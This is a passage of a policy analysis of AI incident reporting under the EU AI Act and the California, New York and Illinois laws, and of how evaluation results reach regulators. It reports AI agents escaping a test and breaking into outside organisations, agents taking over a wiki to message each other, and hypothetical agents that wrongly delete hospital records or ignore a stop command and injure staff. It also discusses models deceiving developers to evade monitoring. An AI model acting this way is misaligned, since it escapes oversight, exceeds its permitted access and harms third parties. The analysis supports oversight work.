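Suppose a Spanish hospital uses an AI agent to remove duplicate patient records. On 3 March the agent deletes 40,000 genuine records. The hospital postpones 120 operations, and one patient suffers lasting harm from the delay. Staff restore the records from a backup on 6 March, and on 10 March the hospital tells the developer of the underlying model what happened. The developer's completed report might look like this:

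| Item | Developer's answer | Could the AI Office compare it across companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3 to 6 March | Yes, if companies agree on when an incident ends |
| Harm and people affected | One patient with lasting harm, 120 postponed operations | Partly, because there is no common scale of severity |
| Chain of events | The agent treated records with missing birth dates as duplicates, and an employee approved the deletion without checking | Only by reading each account |
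| Model | Model M, January version | The name, but not what the version can do |
| Evidence | The hospital and developer hold a log of the agent's actions | Partly, for example whether a log exists |
| Response | The developer blocked bulk deletions without a second approval | Only by reading each account |
| Recommendations | The AI Office should warn other hospitals | Only by reading each account |
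| Root cause | The model ignored an instruction to leave incomplete records alone | Only if companies use the same categories |
| Related patterns | Six similar near misses in the previous month | No, because companies monitor their models differently |

The developer's first report is due on 12 March if it classifies the deletion as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or on 25 March if it classifies it as serious harm to health. The hospital restored the records within three days, so the developer has a reasonable argument for the later date. With that date, it would have to send an update by 22 April. If it resolved the incident on 10 May, the final report would be due by 9 July, more than four months after the deletion.

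A rival reporting the same events might blame the employee who approved the deletion, write that the root cause was still under investigation, and mention no near misses because it never looked for any. The AI Office would then have one report suggesting a recurring fault in the model and another suggesting a customer's mistake.

The number of reports would not show which model is safer, because none of the nine items covers how much people use the model. NHTSA's form also omits the total distance a company's fleet has driven, but crash reports at least contain the same basic fields for every vehicle.

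The Code's evidence item requires developers to describe the material that shows their model's involvement but not to attach it, a limit that matters after the Cruise case. The AI Office would have to ask for the agent's log to check the developer's account. It has had the power to demand information since August 2026, but it would first need a reason to doubt the report.

### A separate system for high-risk uses

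The invented case could also require a report to a second authority. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in recruitment or medical devices. It requires the provider of the finished system to report serious incidents, and that provider may be a different company from the model's developer. If the hospital's agent counted as high-risk, its provider would report to the market surveillance authority in Spain, and the model's developer would report to the AI Office.

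The deadlines under Article 73 are 15 days in general, ten days for a death, and two days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The firm advises companies subject to both duties to align their reporting processes where possible.

The draft form for high-risk systems is more structured than the template for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) begins with the name of the national authority and a reference number. It then has fields for the date of the report, the dates of the incident, the date of detection and the "manufacturer awareness date of reportability", all in the same numerical format. Tick-boxes show whether the report is initial, a follow-up, final, or both initial and final. The form also has free-text fields.

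An authority can use these fields to calculate how long a company took to detect an incident, to recognise that it had to report it, and then to file the report. The AI Act normally uses the term "provider", so the word "manufacturer" suggests that the Commission adapted the form from an existing one for medical devices or other products.

The form still has to work for AI incidents that are unlike product failures. Tech Policy Press published a criticism that the draft form and its guidance assume a single system, a single event and a simple link between cause and harm. Those assumptions would suit a faulty hospital scanner, but would work less well when agents from three companies respond to each other's mistakes and no single system causes the damage.

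The European Commission published the form with draft guidance in September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. The guidance expressly excludes Article 55, so it does not resolve the uncertainties for developers of general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). There was no sign of a final version by early December 2026, and the Commission's consultation page offers only the drafts.

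A delay to the rules for high-risk systems has made the final guidance less urgent. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on the legal information site euaiact.com, it postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for sensitive uses listed in the Act, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Nothing already in force changed, so the duty to report under Article 55 continued.

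It is less clear whether the start date of Article 73 itself moved, because the article is in a later chapter on monitoring and market surveillance, separate from the main requirements for high-risk systems. If its original date of August 2026 still stands, the duty to report applies from then, but it may have little effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk also apply.

A separate proposal from November 2025, the Digital Omnibus Regulation, would create a single EU entry point for digital incident reports. A company hit by a cyberattack could use it to meet several reporting duties at once. The website agentliability-eu.pages.dev lists the EU's data protection and network security laws among those the proposal would amend. Amendments to the AI Act were in a different package, so the entry point probably would not cover serious incidents under that Act, at least at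 first. A developer whose model attacked another company's network and exposed personal data might have to use both the entry point and the AI Office's template.

### The OECD's common framework

Companies that operate in several countries would also benefit if those countries' governments asked similar questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a common list of 29 criteria for describing an incident, the system behind it and its effects on people and the environment. The OECD published the list in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, after reducing it from 88 possible criteria taken from sources that included a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls.

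The framework is not binding, and governments can adapt it to national law. Unlike DATEX II, it provides a shared set of questions but does not ensure that answers arrive in the same format. For example, two countries could both ask how severe the harm was, but one could use a scale from one to five while the other accepts a written description.

The Commission says it wants reporting under the AI Act to align with the OECD framework wherever possible, but it says this in draft guidance on high-risk systems, which excludes general-purpose models. The Code's nine items cover some of the same subjects as the OECD framework, especially harm and the system involved, though they leave developers to describe much more in their own words.

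### What the AI Office has received

No official total of reports to the AI Office appears to be public. The available information comes from a few incidents involving OpenAI in 2026, which the company seems to have treated differently from one another.

In the clearest case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, writing about 18,000 posts over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered the activity, even though the Code suggests that developers monitor public forums for such behaviour. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and the Commission soon confirmed that it had received a report. It did not say when the report had arrived or under which provision OpenAI had filed it, so outsiders can't tell whether the report was on time.

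OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki incident. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working and no known account describes a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Serious damage to property also seems doubtful. Hennis thinks the Code made it easier to file anyway, because it states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more, so using a narrow reading of the law to avoid filing would have looked bad. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed either.

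OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv, for its article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The article presents the lack of a report as a failure to follow the rules, but also says the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require one. The lack of a report therefore does not prove a breach, but the case shows that the AI Office can learn of an incident by other means.

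### Incidents during testing

The most damaging of these incidents involved a model that was not yet on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents were responsible. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

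*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. The paper argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones might not be. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. OpenAI may have told the AI Office only when it published the post or later, which would explain both accounts.

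Article 55 applies to providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by putting it on the market. On this reading, a developer would have no duty to report what an unreleased model did during a test. The Next Web notes that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach chiefly on such a model. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports a broader reading because it refers to serious incidents that result from the "development or use" of a model. The Code likewise covers a model's entire lifecycle. But a recital can only help to interpret the law, and the Code is voluntary.

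An exclusion for unreleased models would leave a large gap. Developers often test their most powerful models before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and those models may have abilities that no public model has. Incidents involving unreleased models are also harder for outsiders to detect, unless the victim is another company that notices the intrusion, as Hugging Face did.

### Staff and enforcement since August 2026

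The reporting duty had applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and fine providers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine providers for giving it incomplete answers, which gives it some leverage over a developer that files a vague report.

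The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear whether they all joined the same unit, and the number of people who read incident reports is not public. A handful of analysts can screen NHTSA's crash reports, but investigating why a model attacked another company requires rarer skills and far more time.

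National authorities are less prepared. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point, which each should have named by August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. This affects Article 73 more than Article 55, and the delay to the high-risk rules gives governments time to catch up.

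The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, within weeks of gaining its new powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict a model, withdraw it or order a recall. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

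Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. Whether it also filed a formal report with the AI Office does not appear to be public. There was no sign by early December that the Commission had fined either company.

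A reporting channel should make investigations like these possible. It is unclear how much the reports contributed to these investigations, because the companies had already disclosed the main incidents publicly. The Commission says it examines the reports closely and expects precise information about corrective measures. Stronger evidence that the channel is useful would be a case in which the AI Office learned of an incident only through a developer's report and then acted on it. The Commission has not made any such case public.

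## Incident reports to California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, California, OpenAI's home state, has required frontier developers to report certain incidents to its emergency office. The state concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify, although AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked an outside company. New York and Illinois will require reports from January 2027, but they define an incident in the same way, so a similar break-in would probably go unreported there too.

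### What California counts as a critical safety incident

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. It applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

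1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

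A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are much lower for injuries than for property damage. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if one person breaks an arm as a result, but probably doesn't have to if the model destroys $900 million worth of data and nobody is hurt, unless the model also deceived the developer. California would not require a report if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, unless someone was injured. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline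 for reporting such a theft.

California legislators narrowed the definition before they passed SB 53. A legislative analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* lists the requirement of death or bodily injury among the late changes. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says the bill was weakened because of lobbying by the technology industry.

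The whistleblower provisions of SB 53 still use a broader definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers a theft of weights that leads to property damage. Such a theft can therefore be a critical safety incident under those provisions without being one that the company has to report.

The computing threshold could create another gap. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations, so a very capable model may fall below 10^26. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, starting by 1 January 2027.

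### Four items and two deadlines

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The reporting form has to cover four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
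- a "short and plain statement" of what happened
- whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model

Only the date and the question about internal use fit into fixed fields. The list leaves out the name of the model, the number of people harmed, the cause and the developer's response, all of which the EU's template covers. Cal OES may ask for more on its own form, but a developer could meet the minimum in a few sentences. The developer may amend the report when it learns more but, unlike signatories of the EU's Code, does not have to send updates.

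Developers submit reports through a secure web portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of the state's cybersecurity centre, links to the portal. Members of the public can also use it, so a company attacked by someone else's AI agents could report the attack directly. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

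Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the state can fine only "large" ones, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The portal also accepts summaries of any assessments large developers make of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Developers often use their most capable models internally, for example to write code or run experiments, before releasing them or without ever releasing them. Large developers must send these summaries to Cal OES every three months, unless they set another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing.

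The state could learn about a dangerous model from these summaries before anyone has been hurt, which it rarely can from the incident reports. But the summaries contain the company's account of its own assessment, and SB 53 does not prescribe their content or directly require a set number of assessments. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses internal risks, so the frequency and depth of the assessments depend largely on what the company has promised.

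A summary also covers possible future events. In it, a developer may explain that a model could escape from its test environment and describe the safeguards against this. If the model later escapes without hurting anyone, the developer might mention the escape in the next summary, but SB 53 does not expressly require that.

### What the public can learn

Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public-records law, and Cal OES must restrict access to reports on internal use to staff who need the information. The agency can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

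From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, notes that the public will therefore not learn which models were involved. If the report counted three incidents, for example, readers could not tell whether they involved three companies or one. With so few cases, Cal OES might also have to omit most details to protect the companies' identities. NHTSA's public crash data, by contrast, include the manufacturers' names.

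A total of zero would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that no serious incidents occurred, that some occurred but fell outside the definition, or that developers failed to report them.

Whistleblowers are one safeguard against missing or incomplete reports, such as Cruise's. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing employees who tell the state attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

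### Why the 2026 break-ins did not require a report

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. None of the incidents triggered SB 53. The state considered the OpenAI case to be below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

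The four categories show why. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the third category also requires death or injury, and none was reported. The first category has the same requirement, so it wouldn't apply even if the models had copied someone's weights. The conduct listed under catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

The fourth category is harder to rule out because it doesn't require any harm. The models had got around OpenAI's controls. But a model can escape through a weakness in its test environment without deceiving anyone, and the escape must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques" or explain how to measure the increase in risk. The developer judges both points first, and a regulator who took a broader view could have reached a different conclusion from California's.

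The models were still being tested, but this seems to have mattered less than it did in the EU. SB 53 applies to any company that has begun to train a frontier model, whether or not the model is on the market, and its form covers internal use. However, a model still in training may not yet count as a frontier model, because the definition requires more than 10^26 training operations.

The state did learn of the break-in, but only because the companies made it public.

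### Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, called for the California law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Constantin, it was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect themselves better against models that try to get around internal security.

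OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct by a model that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring an injury, and the word "could" might bring in some near misses. It probably would not cover the German wiki incident, because OpenAI's agents do not seem to have obtained confidential information there. It also would not cover a model that deceived its developer but never left the company's own systems. The proposal fits the incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI, but California would need a broader definition to learn about different kinds of failure.

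State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the problem began in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his tougher bill, SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, but Pho reports that Wiener considers the veto a mistake. In September 2026, Newsom revived parts of the vetoed bill by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

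The order brought together a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. It also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on independent organisations that check AI systems and one on a state register of AI auditors. The resulting proposals appeared on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

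- more incident reporting
- baseline safety standards that the state sets, instead of each company
- independent testing during training, development and deployment
- procedures for shutting down a model, and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency
- a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input

The announcement refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If that count is right, SB 53's definition missed far more than one unusual case. However, the announcement's proposals are recommendations, and most would presumably need new legislation. It also does not specify which additional incidents companies would have to report. Requiring them to report every escape from a test environment would close the gap that the July break-in exposed, but a shorter deadline or a longer form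 would not.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains how an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers. The current text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

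Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in 2026, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in became public. It was the first state to require independent audits of large developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The three laws compare as follows:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
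|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Reportable incidents | Four categories | The same four | The same four |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
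| Format | Four items, mostly free text | The same four | The same four on the form, but the developer's duty lists only the first three |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every three months, unless the office agrees otherwise | Every three months, unless the agency agrees otherwise |
| Independent audits | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |
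| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

New York's office has more freedom to make its own rules. It can add reporting requirements, so it could ask for the model's name, the cause of an incident or a log of the model's actions. It will charge large developers for its running costs, and they must file a statement listing their owners and contact details before they operate a frontier model in the state. The RAISE Act, unlike the other two laws, has no whistleblower protections.

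Auditors in Illinois may not have to check whether a company reported each incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them to check compliance with Section 10, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk, but the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. Auditors will probably still examine how a company identifies incidents, because its safety framework must describe this. Another section, on equivalent federal rules, refers to audits of "critical safety incident reporting", so the drafters may have intended a broader check.

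Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require a machine-readable format. The requirement covers the risk summaries that large developers publish when they release a model, but not incident reports, which can be plain text.

### One accident, three reports

Suppose an AI agent controls the cooling system of a large developer's data centre in Texas. The agent runs on a frontier model that the developer also sells in California, New York and Illinois. On Monday 1 March 2027, the agent ignores a command to stop, and two technicians are burned before their colleagues switch the agent off. At noon on 3 March, engineers find the ignored command in the logs. On 10 March, the developer formally concludes that it lost control of the model and that this caused the injuries.

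The accident falls into the third category in all three states. The company must report to Illinois by noon on Saturday 6 March, 72 hours after the engineers had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. In New York, the company might argue that its 72 hours began only with the formal conclusion on 10 March. The RAISE Act mentions both starting points without stating which applies, but the earlier one is more likely to apply, since otherwise a company could postpone its report by postponing its conclusion.

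California's deadline is 18 March if the company "discovered" the incident when it found the log entry, or 25 March if it discovered it when it reached its conclusion. California could therefore receive the report 19 days after Illinois. The 24-hour rule would not apply in any of the states, because the agent is off and no longer poses an imminent risk.

The company would file three reports, one in each state, and send the Illinois report to two recipients. All three could use almost the same text: the date, the loss of control that caused injuries, a short description, and a note that the model was in internal use. The RAISE Act would not apply if the agent had instead run on an unreleased model that the company had developed and operated entirely outside New York. SB 53 and the reporting section of the Illinois law have no such express limit.

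If the agent had damaged $20 million worth of servers without injuring anyone, none of the three states would require a report unless the agent had also deceived the company in a way that fit the fourth category.

### Do the states repeat the differences between access points?

The three states use the same four categories of incident and ask almost the same questions, so there is much less variation among them than among the EU's national access points. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this an emerging common model for state regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the subjects of all three laws.

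The states have no common technical format comparable to DATEX II. The lack of one matters less than it would for transport data, because a few companies can copy a few paragraphs into three forms, whereas software has to read thousands of changing road closures. A common severity scale and a shared list of causes would be more useful than a common format, because officials could then compare incidents at different companies.

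Each national access point also holds data about its own country, whereas the three states will mostly receive copies of the same reports. A second and third channel will therefore add little information. They could still help if one state investigates an incident that another has overlooked, or if New York asks questions that California doesn't. New York's office can share reports with "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include other states. California and Illinois mention only the federal government and bodies within their own state governments.

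Because California, New York and Illinois share a definition, when it excludes a type of incident, it does so in all three states. The transport scheme mostly doesn't have this problem. For example, Slovakia's missing data on temporary speed limits doesn't prevent the Netherlands from publishing its own. If California widens its definition and the other two states don't, developers will face different rules in different states, but at least California will receive the missing reports.

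Opinions differ on how serious these weaknesses are. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 "a critical first step". It describes the law's main purpose as generating evidence for later policy while companies design their own safety practices and the government verifies their claims. It also says California should ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and counts how incoming reports are sorted among the important early design choices. Several contributors have since changed jobs, with one now at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, so the report comes from people close to both the agency that receives incident reports and the companies that file them.

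SB 53 failed its first major test as a source of evidence, because the state learned of the most informative incidents of 2026 by other routes. It has done better as a first version that legislators could correct, since California had concrete proposals for changing it within four months of the break-in. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the report on which much of SB 53 is based, told CalMatters before the law took effect that its success would depend heavily on enforcement and on the agencies' resources. A wider definition would bring in more reports, and Cal OES would need staff who can understand them.

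### Federal law

In late 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the Justice Department would have to win in court or the states would have to back down to protect their funding. New York and Illinois both went ahead with their AI legislation after the order.

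Congress could override the states' laws directly, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. No such federal law appeared to be in force by early December 2026. In his November announcement, Newsom criticised the federal government for failing to create any meaningful oversight of AI.

All three laws also let developers switch to federal reporting by following a federal standard that a state agency has recognised. The standard must be at least roughly as strict as the state's own, and Illinois also requires it to include independent audits. New York requires developers that switch to send its office a copy of every federal incident report when they file it. California has no such requirement, so Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports directly and depend on the federal government to pass them on.

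## Evaluation results as data for regulators

Incident reports reach an authority after something has gone wrong, while test results can reveal a risk earlier, for example by showing before release that a model can break into other companies' systems. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must now give the AI Office their results and the conditions of each test. Their written reports have no common data format, which makes the results hard to compare. In November 2026, one OpenAI model scored either 70.3% or 100% on the same test, depending on the software around it.

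### What the EU's Model Reports contain

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the market. According to the Code's text in Zacherl's edition, the report includes:

- all test results that help to explain the model's systemic risks
- how the developer ran and scored each test, and how it got the model to perform at its best (known as elicitation)
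- how the scores compare across model versions, test settings and, where applicable, human performance
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine that judgement

The Code calls for test methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and gives examples, from question sets to simulations. But it leaves the choice of tests to the developer, so two complete reports may have no test in common.

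The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer that the office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it first submits an interim version. The interim version must explain the decision to release the model but need not contain the test results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the office receives them.

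A developer must normally send an update on its most capable models every six months. It must send one sooner if something undermines its case for release, such as further training or access to new tools. The public sees only summaries, which signatories publish "as necessary".

A model that a company uses internally and never sells does not appear to need a Model Report, although California's summaries of internal-use risk may cover it.

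Five samples can show the AI Office what a test looks like, but they are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 2% of the runs of a large test. The chance that five random samples include at least one such run is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10,

or about 10%. With 100 samples it would be about 87%. The office can ask for more samples, and developers must also submit any run that materially helps to explain a risk, but they can do that only if they have noticed it.

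### Access for government testers

Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom mainly get access to the models and produce their own evaluation results. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK AI Security Institute has had similar voluntary arrangements, and in late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company.

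An institute that runs its own tests knows which prompts and tools it used and how many attempts it allowed. It can also run the same test on two companies' models, which isn't possible from the companies' reports alone. But access under these agreements depended on the developers' consent, and the agreements gave neither institute the power to stop a release.

### One model, two scores

A model's test score can change when the experiment that produced it changes. Whether a bridge is open, by contrast, doesn't depend on who reports it, and any driver can check.

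ARC-AGI-3, a test that the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, places an AI system in interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal. The system has to explore, plan and remember what it has learned. A model takes the test through a harness, software that shows it the current state of the environment and carries out its moves. The harness also affects what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has selected, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

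Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a "provider adapter", a setup tailored to OpenAI's models. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar gap two months earlier:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

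A regulator who compared the older model's score with the standard harness to the newer model's score with the adapter would see an improvement of 37.3 points. The improvement was 7.6 points when both models used the standard harness and 0.1 when both used the adapter.

The standard harness score is better for comparing companies, because every model is tested the same way. The adapter score is better evidence of what a model can do for someone with well-designed software, including an attacker. A safety regulator would usually also want the higher score, since a poor harness can hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% in its announcement (EconoTimes, 2026).

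The two GPT-6 Astra runs differed in reasoning effort as well as harness. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before acting, and EconoTimes reports that the standard run used the maximum setting while the adapter run used a different one. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five metrics also changed after the launch. A reader who finds two figures for the same model therefore needs to know when each one was current.

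### The fields of a usable record

The ARC-AGI-3 results show that an evaluation record needs the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the tools and harness, and the date. It should also include the prompts, because clearer instructions can raise a score.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a cyberattack each time it tries. If the developer allows one attempt per task, the expected score is 10%. If it allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the expected score is

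1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

or 65%. The second figure is more relevant if a real attacker could keep trying unnoticed, and the first if a single failure would set off an alarm.

More attempts and more reasoning also cost more. GPT-6 Astra's standard run cost about $26,000. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots the cost per task next to the score, which helps a regulator judge whether a criminal could afford to use an ability or only a large organisation could.

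The record must also explain how the test was graded. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A model that answered every question correctly would lose marks wherever the answer key was wrong. Other tests use a second AI model to grade answers, and a lenient grader can raise every score.

For tests of dangerous abilities, the record should also show whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards. A model that refuses to answer questions about biological weapons may score close to zero even if it could answer them correctly.

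### Inspect logs and a shared schema

Software can already record most of these fields. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source program for testing AI models, in 2024. Inspect saves a log of each test with the model, settings, prompts, tool calls, answers and scores, and other programs can read it. Its coverage of the fields is roughly as follows:

| Field | In an Inspect log? |
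|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning effort | Yes, as the tester specified them |
| Tools and harness | Mostly, if they run through Inspect |
| Prompts | Yes |
| Number of attempts | Yes |
| Cost | Usually as the amount of text processed, from which the tester can calculate a price |
| Grading method | Yes |
| Date and version of the test | Yes |
| Whether safeguards were on | Only if the tester notes it |
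| Other runs that the developer left out | No |

The last row matters most if developers supply the logs themselves. A company could run a test 20 times and submit only the most favorable log, and every field in that log would still be accurate.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, both use Inspect. Other testers use programs that structure their output differently. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, has proposed a shared schema called Every Eval Ever that would bring test results from different programs into one structure, roughly as DATEX II does for road data.

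Neither the Code nor the state laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to submit test results in either format. Illinois comes closest, because the risk summaries that developers publish there must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools" but doesn't specify any, so the Commission could probably recommend a log format without new legislation.

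Giving regulators full evaluation logs would have drawbacks. The log of a biology test could contain instructions for making a pathogen, and the log of a coding test could reveal trade secrets. If the test questions leaked, developers might train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate later scores. An authority that collects logs would need much better security than the operator of a timetable portal.

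### OpenAI's case for perplexity

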